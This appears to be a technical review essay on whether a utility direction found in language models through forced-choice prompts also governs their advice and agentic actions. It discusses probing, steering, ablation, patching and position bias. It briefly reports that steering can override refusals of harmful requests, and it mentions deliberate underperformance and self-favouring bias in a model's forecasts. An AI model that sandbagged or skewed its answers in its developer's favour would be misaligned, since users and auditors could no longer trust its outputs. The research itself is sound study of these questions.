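# Whether a utility direction found in forced-choice prompts also drives a language model's free-form and agentic decisions

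## What a utility direction is and what is in dispute

A utility direction is a pattern in a language model's internal activity that predicts how strongly the model favours an option when a prompt makes it choose between two. Researchers find the pattern by giving the model many pairs of options and recording its choices. They can then change what the model chooses by pushing its internal activity along the pattern.

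Suppose a prompt tells a model to choose between finishing a short story (A) and checking a proof (B), and it usually chooses the proof. Steering it along the utility direction towards the story makes it choose the story almost every time. With the same steering still applied, a user writes, "I have a half-finished story, a proof nobody has checked and one free evening. Any thoughts?" The model could recommend either task or something else, such as going to bed early, because the prompt doesn't restrict the reply to A or B. The dispute is over whether we should expect the steering to move this answer towards the story too.

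The advice should shift toward the story if the push made the model value the story more in general, but it should stay the same if the push only affected how the model picks a letter from a two-item menu. Two easily confused kinds of evidence bear on this. Behavioural evidence comes from outputs alone. For example, a model that picks proofs over stories in pairs might also recommend proofs in its advice. Causal evidence comes from changing the model's internal activity and observing how the output changes. Behavioural evidence cannot show by itself that one direction drives both picks and advice, because the two could agree even if they came from separate mechanisms that training happened to shape alike.

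### Activations, probes and interventions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a long list of numbers called activations. Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight Google model that researchers have used for much of this work, has 62 layers and 5,376 numbers per token. Each layer computes an update from the list and adds it to the list, and the running total is called the residual stream. Within each layer, attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, while the rest of the layer processes each token separately. The model uses the list at the last token to compute a score for every possible next token, and it generates text by choosing tokens based on those scores.

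A direction is an arrow in that 5,376-dimensional space, and any set of activations lies some distance along it. A linear probe uses this distance to predict an option's utility. Fitting the probe means taking many options, each with activations x and a utility score μ, and finding the weights w and constant b that bring w·x + b as close as possible to μ. The weights w are the candidate utility direction.

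A successful probe shows only that the information can be read from the model's activations. In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) had a smaller Gemma model choose the number 1, 2 or 3 for points, in prompts that tied 3 to a feeling of pain or 2 to a feeling of pleasure. A probe told the pain prompts from the pleasure prompts perfectly from the first layers, where the model has done little more than look up the words, and simple word counts carried much of the same signal. But pushing the activations along the pain-pleasure direction had the largest effect on the choice between 2 and 3 in the later of the sixteen layers they examined.

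Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the model's activations as it runs, replacing h with h + c·v, where v is the direction at unit length and c sets the strength and sign. If the output shifts in step with c, the direction is sufficient to influence it. Ablation tests whether the direction is necessary by subtracting the activations' component along it, which gives h − (h·v)v. Activation patching copies activations from one run into another, for example from a run where the model was about to pick B into one where it was about to pick A. If the model then picks B, the copied activations carried the information that determined the choice.

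All of these methods can mislead. A large enough push along the direction moves activations to values that never occur in normal use, and the model may then behave oddly for reasons unrelated to preference. If an ablation has no effect, that may only mean the model holds the same information somewhere else.

### Forced choice, free-form responses and agentic tasks

A forced-choice prompt names two options and requires the model to pick one. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) described two states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked the model which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann et al., 2026) offered the model two tasks and had it choose one to complete. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova et al., 2026) had twenty models perform tasks as well as rank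 them. A choice that commits the model to some work is harder to dismiss as mere talk, but the model is still choosing from options the prompt supplies.

A free-form response is text that the model writes without a fixed list of permitted answers, such as advice, an essay or a recommendation. In an agentic task, the model works over several steps, usually with tools, and its decisions are actions such as searches, clicks or purchases. These categories are not sharply separated from forced choice. For example, an agent that must choose one of four moves at every step of a maze is arguably closer to forced choice than to giving open-ended advice.

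### From picks to utilities

Models do not pick with perfect consistency. The same pair may get a different answer on a second try, or when the two options swap places. Mazeika and colleagues dealt with this by applying to language models an old tool from the study of human judgement, the Thurstonian model. It treats each option as having a value that fluctuates from one occasion to the next around an average μ, following a bell curve, and assumes that the option with the higher value on the occasion wins. The chance of picking A over B is then

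P(A over B) = Φ(μ_A − μ_B)

where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution, the function that gives the share of a standard bell curve lying below a given point. Equal utilities give 50%, and a gap of 0.5 gives 69%. The full version divides the gap by the combined spread of the two fluctuations. The short form, which appears in *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an early report on the same project as Gilg and colleagues' paper, in effect treats that spread as the same for every pair and uses it as the unit.

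The fitted utilities are the μ values that make the recorded choices most likely. The μ values affect predictions only through their differences, so adding ten to every μ changes no prediction, and a utility of 2 can be interpreted only relative to the others.

Mazeika and colleagues had 23 models choose between outcomes from a set of 500, then fitted utilities to the choices. The fit improved with model size, and circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A) fell below 1% in the largest models. Linear probes could also predict the utilities from the models' activations. Gilg and colleagues fitted a direction in the activations to choices between tasks, named it the preference vector, and found that steering along it changes which task Gemma-3-27B picks. A good fit means that one number per option summarises a model's choices in forced-choice prompts, but it doesn't show whether anything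 in the model uses that number in other formats.

### Four accounts of what the direction does

The most natural reading is that the direction is a general decision variable, an internal quantity that influences which option the model chooses, whatever form its response takes. Gilg and colleagues suggest that models may represent how much they like each option they consider, much as people do. Two-option prompts would then be a convenient way to measure a quantity that influences all of the model's choices. Recommending, ranking and choosing a tool all involve favoring one thing over another, and it would not be surprising if training had produced one mechanism for all of them.

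But answering multiple-choice questions is also a separate skill, and models get a lot of practice at it. It involves comparing the listed items, choosing one and producing its label. A circuit specific to this format could use a signal that correlates with utility and still stay inactive when the prompt contains no list. Steering would then work very well in forced choice but would not change the advice given to the user with the free evening.

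A third possibility is that the value signal is real and present outside forced-choice prompts, but only some of the model's processes use it. It might affect which option the model selects without affecting its effort or planning. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, report behaviour consistent with this. Models that ranked outcomes very consistently wrote no better when success would bring about an outcome they ranked high than when it would bring about one they ranked low. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, found a related gap in agents. At steps where an agent took the worse action, a probe could often identify the better one from the agent's activations. "Value" in that study means the prospect of success at the assigned task, not a liking for it, so the parallel is only suggestive.

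On the last and most deflationary account, steering may produce a broad change of tone or willingness that only looks like preference. The task sets used to derive the preference vector include many harmful requests, which the model ranks lowest. A probe fitted to such a ranking could easily learn something like eagerness versus reluctance. Adding eagerness to the tokens that describe the story and reluctance to those that describe the proof would then make the model choose the story, without it having weighed the two tasks against each other in any richer sense.

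Inside forced choice the four accounts predict much the same thing. They come apart elsewhere.

| Account | Recommendations and rankings | Quality of work | Multi-step decisions | Prompts with nothing to choose between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General decision variable | Shift towards the steered option | Better work for favoured outcomes, if effort is itself a decision | Shift towards the steered option | Little change |
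| Format-specific answering circuit | No change | No change | No change, unless each step presents a list | No change |
| Value signal read for selecting only | Shift towards the steered option | No change | Weak or no change where the action depends on planning | Little change |
| Broad change of tone or willingness | More or less enthusiasm for everything, with the order largely intact | May change across the board | More or fewer refusals, little redirection | Clear change of tone |

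The general decision variable and the change of tone are the hardest pair to separate, because both predict that steering will alter free text. Finding that a steered model writes differently therefore does little to show that it decides differently. A better test is whether the model supports the story more and the proof less, rather than becoming warmer about both. This test is imperfect, because eagerness confined to the tokens about the story could produce the same result. Prompts such as "tell me about yourself" also help, because a change of tone should be obvious in the answers, while a pure decision variable would have little effect on them.

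A single direction can combine general valuation with eagerness, and this is perhaps likely because a probe picks up whatever correlates with utility in its training data. An answering circuit may then amplify both when the prompt lists options. In that case, the direction would likely have a large effect on forced choices, a smaller effect on advice, and possibly none on effort. The mixture could also differ between models.

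### Why the answer matters

Forced-choice utilities are easy to collect, which makes them attractive for auditing a model's values, and some results have been alarming. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from the choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Whether this should worry a hospital that drafts triage guidance with such a model depends on whether the utilities behind those choices also influence the draft. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a model cannot strategically pursue bad goals, for instance by deliberately underperforming, unless its preferences influence its behaviour.

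Something like a value can affect a model's ordinary answers. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic, gave a lower probability that the AI bubble would pop when the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic than when the company was OpenAI. This evidence is behavioural and does not connect the bias to any direction fitted on forced-choice pairs. Betley and colleagues also avoid assuming that a model pursues a given value in every context, and the same caution seems right for forced-choice results.

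This question also matters to anyone who hopes to change a model's preferences by editing its activations. If the direction is a general decision variable, a developer could correct a bad preference there and the correction would carry over to advice and actions, but if it is part of a format-specific circuit, the same edit would change only the model's test answers. That may be worse than no edit, because the audit would no longer detect the bad preference. If the direction is largely willingness, the edit will have unwanted side effects, and Gilg and colleagues did find that pushing along the preference vector can override refusals of harmful requests.

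Another question is whether models have anything like desires. According to *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, a desire is, on many philosophical views, an evaluative representation that drives behaviour. An evaluative representation represents a thing as good or bad. For example, representing ice cream as good is evaluative, whereas representing it as cold is descriptive. Some theories also treat evaluative representations as necessary, but not sufficient, for experiences that feel good or bad. Gilg and colleagues do not conclude that models have such experiences.

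Researchers disagree about how much behaviour a representation has to drive before it counts as a desire. Wang and colleagues define preferences as stable dispositions to choose certain kinds of tasks, and by that definition a consistent forced-choice result is already evidence of a preference. The post *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a companion to Zhou and Ackerman's paper, requires more. It argues that wanting something shows in the effort made to get it, and that a paired choice gives no opportunity for effort, so we should assume by default that these models have no desires until someone finds evidence that they do. This standard may be too strict. A quantity that shaped a model's advice and tool use, but not how hard it worked, would fall short of human wanting but would still be much more than a habit of answering A or B.

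## How the direction is fitted and validated on pairwise choices

How widely a utility direction applies may depend on the prompts used to fit it, since it can reflect their quirks. The best-documented example is the preference vector that Gilg and colleagues fitted on Gemma-3-27B. They took the model's choices from prompts offering two tasks and its activations from prompts containing a single task.

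### Collecting the choices

The 6,000 tasks came from five public datasets: WildChat (real requests to ChatGPT), Alpaca (short instructions), MATH (competition problems), BailBench (harmful requests) and STRESS-TEST (requests that bring a model's values into conflict). *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* gives the full two-task prompt, which instructs Gemma to choose one task and complete it, starting its response with "Task A:" or "Task B:".

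Six thousand tasks make about 18 million pairs, too many to run. The project therefore used a method from Mazeika and colleagues, which starts with a random set of pairs and fits utilities to the results. It then queries pairs whose utilities are close and whose tasks have had few comparisons, refits the utilities, and repeats. Close pairs are more informative because if the model always picks A, we learn only that A is well ahead, not by how much. In the project's first round, about 15 comparisons per task gave stable results. Three repeat runs produced utilities that correlated with the original ones at r = 0.94.

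### Fitting the probe to single tasks

The researchers then gave Gemma each task alone, as an ordinary request, and recorded the activations at the end-of-turn token, the marker that closes the user's message. By that token the model has processed the whole task but has not begun to answer. They fitted the probe by ridge regression, which minimises

Σ (w·x_i + b − μ_i)² + α‖w‖²

where i runs over the training tasks. The second term penalises large weights. Without it, a probe with 5,376 weights could match the utilities of 5,000 training tasks exactly, noise included, and then do badly on new ones. The setting of α mattered little. Raising it from 1,000 to about 21,500 kept the correlation on validation tasks between 0.86 and 0.87.

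The activations come from prompts that contain only one task, which rules out the most obvious way the direction could be an artefact of the two-option format. These prompts have no answer letters, no first or second position, and no competing task, so the probe cannot have learned a signal meaning "the answer is B" or "this task won the comparison". The probe reads something that is present when the model is about to do a single task.

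But the utilities still come from pairwise choices, so they will reflect any bias specific to choosing between two tasks. Suppose Gemma tends to pick the task with the more obvious opening line because it must start writing straight away. Tasks with easy openings would get high utilities, and the probe would learn to detect signs of an easy opening, which single-task activations may well contain. The probe would then seem to measure a general preference for certain tasks, but its scores would partly reflect the demands of the two-task prompt.

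A reader of *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* commented that the probe might only be detecting that a task is likely to be the focus of the text that follows. That can't be the full explanation, because it is true of every task in a single-task prompt. But the probe could still be detecting how strongly the text will focus on the task, which is close to the deflationary view that the direction mostly represents eagerness.

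Single-task activations do not rule out a circuit used only to answer forced-choice prompts, because a signal can be present in the model's activations on ordinary prompts without the model using it.

Mazeika and colleagues also separated choices from activations when they trained utility probes. They passed each outcome through the model on its own and used forced choices between outcomes as the training signal. The probes gave a mean and a variance for each outcome's utility, and the researchers measured how well these predicted the model's choices in test pairs. Accuracy improved with depth in the network and with model size, and in the largest models it approached the accuracy of utilities fitted directly to the choices, without activations. But the paper reports no steering with these probes, so the evidence is not causal. To change a model's utilities, the researchers fine-tuned it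 on a new set of choices.

### How well the probe predicts

Gilg and colleagues tested the Gemma probe on 1,000 tasks that were not in its training data and whose utilities came from a separate run of choices. Its predictions correlated with those utilities at about 0.87. For a harder test, they sorted the tasks into 14 topics, trained the probe on 13 and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each topic. The correlation fell only to 0.83. On Qwen-3.5-122B, a larger open-weight model from Alibaba, the two correlations were 0.94 and 0.87.

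A probe could score well just by recognising what a task is about. If Gemma likes mathematics, a probe could predict utility by detecting maths problems, without detecting any representation of liking. Gilg and colleagues tested for this by fitting the same kind of probe to the output of a text encoder, a separate model that summarises a text's content as numbers. The probes on Gemma and Qwen both predicted utility better than the encoder probe did, by a wider margin on held-out topics.

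The size of that margin depends heavily on the encoder. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* used a very small encoder, which reached only 0.35 on held-out topics, compared with 0.82 for Gemma's own activations. After a commenter called the comparison unfair, the author tried the much larger Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which Gilg and colleagues later adopted. It did almost as well as a probe on Gemma's activations from before instruction tuning, which had reached 0.63. So the content of a task predicts much more of its utility than the first comparison suggested, though not all of it.

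Better evidence comes from keeping the task fixed and changing what the model prefers. When Gilg and colleagues added an instruction such as "You adore cheese", the probe's scores for cheese-related tasks moved closely with the model's choices (r about 0.95). They also told Gemma to play a character who enjoys causing harm. The probe scored harmful exchanges 4.52 points below benign ones on the same topic by default, but 1.15 points above them under this persona. The text encoder, given the same conversations, still scored harmful exchanges below benign ones.

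That reversal appeared only in Gemma, and only when the researchers read the probe at the end of an answer they had written into the model's turn. At the end of the user's message, where they had fitted the probe, the gap shrank towards zero but did not reverse. The cheese and persona results are still hard to explain if the probe only recognises topics, but all of this evidence is correlational.

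### Steering the choice

To test for an effect, Gilg and colleagues reused the two-task prompt. They added the vector to the activations over every token of one task's description and subtracted it over the other's. They expressed the strength c as a fraction of the activations' average length and reported results up to 0.06, because larger values made the text less coherent.

At layer 23, the chance that Gemma picked the steered task rose from about 0.01 at c = −0.06 to about 0.99 at c = +0.06. The effect was about as large when one task was harmful and the other benign, so steering could overcome one of the model's strongest preferences. Random directions of the same size had no effect, which shows that disturbing a task's tokens is not enough by itself to change the choice.

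Steering only one task's tokens gave a swing of 0.498, about half as large. Between two benign tasks, nearly all of this swing came from steering a task down, and steering one up barely raised its chance of selection. Gilg and colleagues suspect saturation, meaning that Gemma already values most benign tasks so highly that there is little room to raise them. Results under the cruel persona, which dislikes constructive work, offer some support, because steering up one of two benign tasks there raised its chance of selection above 0.7. But the asymmetry would also make sense if the vector mainly represented reluctance, since a model already willing to do both tasks has little reluctance to remove.

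The same vector worked when the prompt gave Gemma other characters to play, although the researchers had fitted it without any persona. Across six personas, steering both tasks moved the choice from about 0.05 to about 0.95 on average.

Some of the settings were not independent of the results. The researchers picked layer 23 by steering 50 pairs, then measured the effect on 150 pairs from the same pool of tasks, with some overlap. They also extended the range to 0.06 after seeing results on the 150 pairs, so they describe the range as exploratory. None of this could plausibly account for an effect so large. However, layer 23 is where steering moves forced choices most, and a different layer could be best for changing a model's advice.

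The probe predicts best around layer 32, not layer 23, while steering works mainly between layers 17 and 26. Each steering test used the probe fitted at its own layer, and probes from different layers point in similar directions only from about layer 26 onwards. Gilg and colleagues describe the preference vector as a single axis that is stable across most of the network, but the probe that steers choices best comes from just before the direction stabilizes.

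The project's first steering experiment had a much smaller effect. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* reported a shift of about 17 percentage points and called the causal evidence weak. Several settings changed between the two experiments.

| Setting | *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* | Gilg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training tasks for the probe | 10,000 | 5,000 |
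| Token that supplied the activations | Marker that opens the model's turn | Marker that closes the user's turn |
| Layer of the fitted direction | 31 | 23 |
| Test pairs | 300 on which Gemma was undecided | 150, balanced between harmful and benign tasks |
| Steering strength | 3% of activation size, where the effect peaked | Up to 6% |
| Effect on choice | About 17 points | From about 0.01 to 0.99 |

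The choice of layer most likely explains the difference. Layer 31 is outside the range where the later experiment found strong steering, so steering there probably came too late to have much effect. The choice of token probably mattered little, because probes fitted at the two markers predict utilities almost equally well. The choice of pairs, if anything, makes the difference more surprising, because a model should be easier to steer when it is undecided. However, some of those pairs counted as undecided only because Gemma always chose whichever task came first, and those choices may have been hard to change.

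The gap between the two results is also larger than it looks in percentages. Under the Thurstonian model, a 17-point shift on an evenly balanced pair corresponds to a little over 0.4 units of utility, and a shift from 0.01 to 0.99 corresponds to about 4.7 units. These figures are rough because they treat an average over many pairs as a single pair, but the later intervention was clearly several times stronger.

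### The null result on Qwen

Steering mostly failed on Qwen-3.5-122B, even though the probe predicted utilities better there than on Gemma. Gilg and colleagues ran a pilot with ten pairs at six layers, and the swing ranged from −0.05 to +0.06, while the comparable swing on Gemma was 0.94. The largest value on Qwen came from layer 38, where the probe's correlation with held-out utilities was 0.946. Steering up to 40 times harder at that layer produced swings between 0.05 and 0.17, with no steady increase.

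Ten pairs are too few to distinguish 0.06 from zero, but they are enough to detect an effect as large as the one seen on Gemma. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the cause may be Qwen's mixture-of-experts architecture, which sends each token through a few of many specialised sub-networks. Other researchers have found that adding a single direction has weaker effects on such models.

The choice of layers may also have contributed to the weak steering effect on Qwen. On Gemma, steering works best between about 27% and 42% of the way through the network. The six layers tested on Qwen are at 25%, 50%, 58%, 69%, 79% and 90%, so none falls within that range. The test of stronger pushes used the layer at 79%, a depth where steering no longer works on Gemma. The two models may not do comparable work at comparable depths. Still, because the tests skipped Gemma's best range, they are only weak evidence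 that Qwen lacks a direction that steers its choices. The Qwen results do show that a probe can predict choices very accurately at a layer where pushing along its direction hardly changes them.

### Whether choices normally depend on the direction

The Gemma steering result shows that the vector can change choices, but not that Gemma's choices normally depend on it. Although the vector tracks utility even without steering, the model might still make its choices by other means and respond to the vector only when steering makes it unusually strong.

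The push is large enough to make this a real possibility. If activations were spread evenly over all 5,376 dimensions, the typical amount along any one direction would be about 1.4% of their length, and the strongest push was over four times that. Real activations are not evenly spread, so this is only a rough guide. It would be more informative to compare the push with the natural gap along the vector between a task Gemma usually chooses and one it rarely chooses.

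Gilg and colleagues tested the question more directly with ablation. They removed the component along the preference vector from every token's activations, at one or more layers, and had Gemma choose again. Every task then had the same value, zero, along the vector at those layers, so if Gemma chose by comparing tasks along it, many choices should have changed, especially between closely matched tasks. But Gemma's most common pick over three runs stayed the same on 98–99% of pairs, including after removal at layer 23, where steering has the strongest effect.

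This measure could miss some changes, because a preference that weakened from 95% to 70% would usually leave the most common pick the same. Still, if the picks depended heavily on the vector, more than one or two in a hundred should have changed.

Gilg and colleagues offer two explanations. The first, which they consider the simplest, is that the computation behind Gemma's choices is spread over many directions, so the model can still make them without this one. The other is that removing any single direction out of 5,376 is too small a change to matter, in which case the experiment provides little evidence about this direction in particular. They say that deciding between the two would require removing a whole set of directions at once.

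The control condition fits the second reading poorly. Removing a random direction changed about 4% to 25% of picks, depending on the layers, so removing a single direction can be enough to affect the model's choices. On the first reading, a random direction may happen to overlap with directions the model uses. But it is strange that removing a random direction changes more choices than removing one that predicts and can control them, and this makes the 98–99% figure harder to interpret.

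Another of their experiments supports the idea of redundancy. They fitted a probe, removed its direction from the recorded activations, fitted a new probe to what remained, and repeated this. The new probes predicted the utilities of held-out tasks almost as well as the first, so information about utility is available along several directions. But on topics missing from the training data, prediction collapsed once the first direction was removed, so the later probes seem to have relied on topic-specific features. Gemma could perhaps use such features when the preference vector is removed, at least for the familiar kinds of task in these pairs.

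The preference vector might therefore be one of several signals that normally affect a choice, any one of which can be removed without changing the choice. It might also be a correlate of utility that has little effect on the model's choices until someone amplifies it. In that case, even a steering effect that carried over from forced choices to advice would explain little about why the unsteered model gives the advice it does.

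## What the two-option format itself contributes

A forced-choice prompt requires a model to take several steps that ordinary advice does not. Suppose the prompt lists the short story as A and the proof as B. The model has to evaluate each task in some way, link the story to "A" and the proof to "B", compare the tasks, choose one, retain that choice until its answer begins, and write the matching label. A model advising the user with the free evening also has to evaluate the tasks, but it doesn't need a label.

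How widely a direction affects a model's responses depends on which stage of the choice it acts on. A direction that represents the model's evaluation of each task could influence any response that involves those tasks, while one that only makes the model write "B" has no effect when B isn't an option. A direction that acts on the comparison between tasks could also affect free-form advice, since good advice often involves comparing options. But a forced choice has to select one task even when the model rates both almost equally, so a small change can decide the entire answer, whereas the same change might alter only the emphasis of a paragraph of advice.

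A direction could also mark a listed option as the answer without representing how much the model values it. This signal would be on the option tokens, where Gilg and colleagues add the preference vector. Amplifying it would change choices as effectively as amplifying a preference for the task. They fitted the vector on single-task prompts, which have no list of options, but the preference signal could still overlap with the one that marks the answer.

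### How models turn options into a letter

Researchers have studied these stages mostly with factual questions that have one right answer, so the results may not apply to preferences. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) traced the answers of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model, to two groups of attention heads, the parts of a layer that copy information between tokens. "Content gatherer" heads bring information about the correct answer's text to the final token, and "correct letter" heads use it to raise the score of the matching letter. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) points out that the letter heads behaved somewhat differently with labels other than A, B, C and D. The letter heads would have no use in free-form advice, which doesn't require choosing a lettered option.

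Later work suggests that models look up the answer's letter late, after working out the answer's position in the list. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested this in *MIB* by copying activations between prompts that differed in both the position of the right answer and the letters. If the copied signal means "third", the model should give whichever letter stands third in the receiving prompt, but if it means "C", the model should answer "C" wherever that letter stands. At the best layer, they isolated a position signal that behaved as predicted in 91–100% of cases on simple colour questions in three models, and in 84–88% of cases on school science questions in two models.

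In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) examined when two small models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B, choose an answer and when they link it to a letter. They shuffled the letters but kept the answers in the same order. Just after the last option, a probe could read the winning position but not the winning letter, which became readable only near the point where the model writes it.

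Wong and colleagues ran an experiment that closely resembles steering on option tokens. At the line break after each option, a linear probe could read whether the model would select that option. They copied this single value from one prompt into another with a different right answer. In Llama, the edit recovered 75–87% of the difference between the prompts in the score of the copied answer's letter, and in Qwen it recovered 38–45%. Pushing along one direction on the options can therefore shift a multiple-choice answer even when the question is only about an object's colour, so a large swing in forced choice is weak evidence that a direction represents liking.

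The preference vector may well overlap with this kind of signal. Gilg and colleagues found that it separates true statements from false ones in Gemma, with scores about 1.9 standard deviations apart. They interpret this as a sign that the vector generalises to a broader kind of evaluation. They may be right, since a helpful assistant presumably prefers saying true things. But a vector that tracks both preference and correctness could also feed a circuit that picks the right item from a list.

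Language models also track items by position outside multiple-choice questions. After reading "Pete loves jam and Ann loves pie", a model can find who loves pie by locating pie in the second clause and retrieving the name from that clause. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) found positional pointers like this in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In lists of twenty such clauses, the pointers almost fully controlled the answer for items at either end. For items in the middle, they accounted for only about 20% of the smallest Gemma model's behaviour, and models relied more on pointers tied to the words themselves.

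A two-option prompt has no middle position, so it is ideal for a positional pointer. But the message about the free evening also mentions the story first and the proof second, so a signal meaning "the second one" could work there too, if the model had any reason to single out one item. Such a signal is limited to prompts that present candidates in order, but these include more than the prompts that require a letter as the answer.

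### Copying a choice between prompts

Gilg and colleagues used activation patching to look for a stored choice in Gemma-3-27B. They took 100 tasks and presented all 4,950 pairs in both orders. For each pair, they saved the activations at the end-of-turn token in one order and pasted them into the prompt with the opposite order. When they did this at every layer, Gemma's choice flipped in 56.9% of 9,611 cases. So by the time Gemma starts its answer, the activations at this one token are often enough to determine which task it picks.

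To find out what information the position holds, they repeated the experiment on 200 orderings and varied the receiving prompt. When the receiving prompt contained the same two tasks, about 84% of choices flipped. This is well above 56.9%, so these orderings were probably easier to flip than most, and the differences between conditions are more informative than the flip rates themselves.

Renaming the tasks from "Task A" and "Task B" to "Task 1" and "Task 2" lowered the flip rate only to about 75%, so the stored choice cannot be mainly a letter. This fits the finding that models look up the label late.

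When Gilg and colleagues replaced both tasks with unrelated ones, about 31% of choices still flipped. The copied activations came from a prompt about other tasks, so they could not contain an evaluation of the new ones, but they could still carry a signal meaning "pick whatever is in slot A". That signal has no meaning in a prompt without slots, so the 31% is direct evidence that part of the stored choice is specific to the format. Gilg and colleagues attribute the other 53 percentage points to a signal for a particular task, which works only if that task is available. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found a similar limit on word-based pointers. A copied pointer to "cod" had no effect in a prompt that didn't mention cod.

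But a task signal cannot simply add 53 points to the flips that a slot signal produces, because the two signals conflict whenever the tasks are the same and the order is reversed. Suppose Gemma prefers the proof in either order, and the proof is A in the prompt that supplies the activations but B in the receiving prompt. A copied signal for slot A would switch the choice to the story, while a copied signal for the proof would leave it unchanged. The task signal could cause flips only on pairs where Gemma's preferred task changes with the order.

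If most of the 200 orderings involved stable preferences, then the 84% is mainly evidence of a slot signal, and something else must explain the drop to 31%. The drop may occur because, with new tasks, Gemma's own choice is often already in the slot that the copied activations favour, so there is nothing to flip. But pasting in activations from an unrelated prompt may disturb some choices at random, which would inflate the 31%. The experiment is better evidence that a slot signal exists than of its size. Gilg and colleagues call the evidence in this part of their paper tentative.

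Steering on the task tokens works in layers 17–26. Patching a single layer at the end-of-turn token has almost no effect up to layer 24, becomes effective over layers 25–27, flips more than half of choices in layers 28–34, and stops working at layer 35. This suggests that Gemma first builds up something like a value on the tokens of each task, then writes the winner onto the end-of-turn token, and has finished using it by layer 35. Steering at layer 23 would then change the inputs to the comparison, while patching at layer 30 would replace its result.

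On this picture, the later answer step could be entirely specific to forced choice even if the value signal feeding it is not. The layer ranges don't show whether Gemma also uses that signal when it writes advice or only in the answer step. They also don't prove that steering works through the end-of-turn token. Researchers could check this by steering the tasks and restoring that token's unsteered activations. If the choice went back to normal, the effect of steering would have to pass through the winner stored there.

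Removing the preference vector from every token barely changed Gemma's choices, even at layer 32, in the middle of the range where patching works. The stored winner therefore cannot lie mainly along the preference vector. This counts against the simplest format-specific account, in which the vector is the model's stored answer, but the vector could still be an input that only the answer step uses.

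Wong and colleagues got a different result when they edited the stored winner. Their edits had almost no effect just after the last option and had a large effect only at the final token before the letter. The two experiments may not conflict, though, because Wong and colleagues changed only the few dimensions that their probe used, while Gilg and colleagues replaced the full set of activations.

### Position and label effects in the answers

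Behavioural evidence shows that the order of the options affects what models choose, as we would expect if they store choices partly as slots. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) formally states the ideal that if two labels stand for the same option, a model should choose each label equally often. Real models can be far from this. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), models chose between pairs of texts in both orders, and order decided the outcome for 8% to 84% of pairs, depending on the run, with a median of 40% across 27 runs.

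The order of the options still affects recent frontier models' choices. *Tampered ML* (2026) had models compare a machine-learning study design with a version containing a deliberate flaw, and they often picked the sound design in one order but not the other. When Claude Opus 4.6 was right in only one order, its explanation identified the flaw 92% of the time, so position can override a correct judgement.

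The bias doesn't always favour the same position. Most of the fifteen models in *PerSo* (2026) were close to balanced, but three, including a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, chose the second option 60% to 65.5% of the time. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), models chose early options more often as the list grew. They did so even when the researchers reversed the numbering, so the cause was the option's position rather than its label.

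Position bias also persists when the letters are removed. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found it in reward models, which score answers during the training of other models, both when the options were lettered and when they were written as running text separated by commas. A prompt that drops "A" and "B" but still lists two tasks is therefore still not a free-form test.

Option order mostly adds noise to the fitted utilities. Gilg and colleagues randomised the order of each pair, so position should not favour any task on average, but position bias still compresses the utility scale. Suppose a model chooses by position on 40% of trials and by preference on the rest. A task it always prefers would win 80% of comparisons (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5), which the Thurstonian model would convert into a gap of about 0.84 units, however strong the underlying preference. Position bias probably affects close pairs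 most. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, reports that the bias is strongest when the options differ little in quality, and the fitting procedure deliberately queries tasks with similar utilities.

### When the model may decline to choose

Forced choice also hides indifference. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) re-examined the finding by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values lives differently depending on the country. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in every pair of eleven countries, in both directions. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, it favoured some countries over others, much as Mazeika and colleagues had found. On a five-point scale with a "no preference" midpoint, it chose the midpoint for every pair.

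They also tested the effect of direct comparison itself. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters to express opposite ends of six cultural dimensions, such as individualism and collectivism. Five models then either compared the two versions or rated each one separately. The method significantly changed the measured preference on three of the six dimensions. Separate ratings clustered around neutral, while direct comparisons were more spread out, so showing two options together may magnify a difference that has little effect when the model rates each alone. Two superficial changes to survey questions, reversing the answer scale and requiring a number instead of words, also often shifted the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries in human responses.

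In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) studied indifference more systematically in 24 models. They used two methods to measure how the models rank sixteen values, such as truthfulness and privacy. For stated preferences, they asked which of two values should take priority, covering every pair in both orders with five wordings. For revealed preferences, they presented 3,000 concrete dilemmas with two possible actions and recorded which values the chosen action served. With either method, they could limit the model to two answers or also allow "equal" and "depends". They left those neutral answers out of the rankings, then calculated the rank correlation between stated and revealed preferences.

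| Stated preferences | Revealed preferences | Correlation between the two rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varied widely between models; about 0.2 for Llama-3.1-405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced choice | Higher across models; about 0.7 for Llama-3.1-405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

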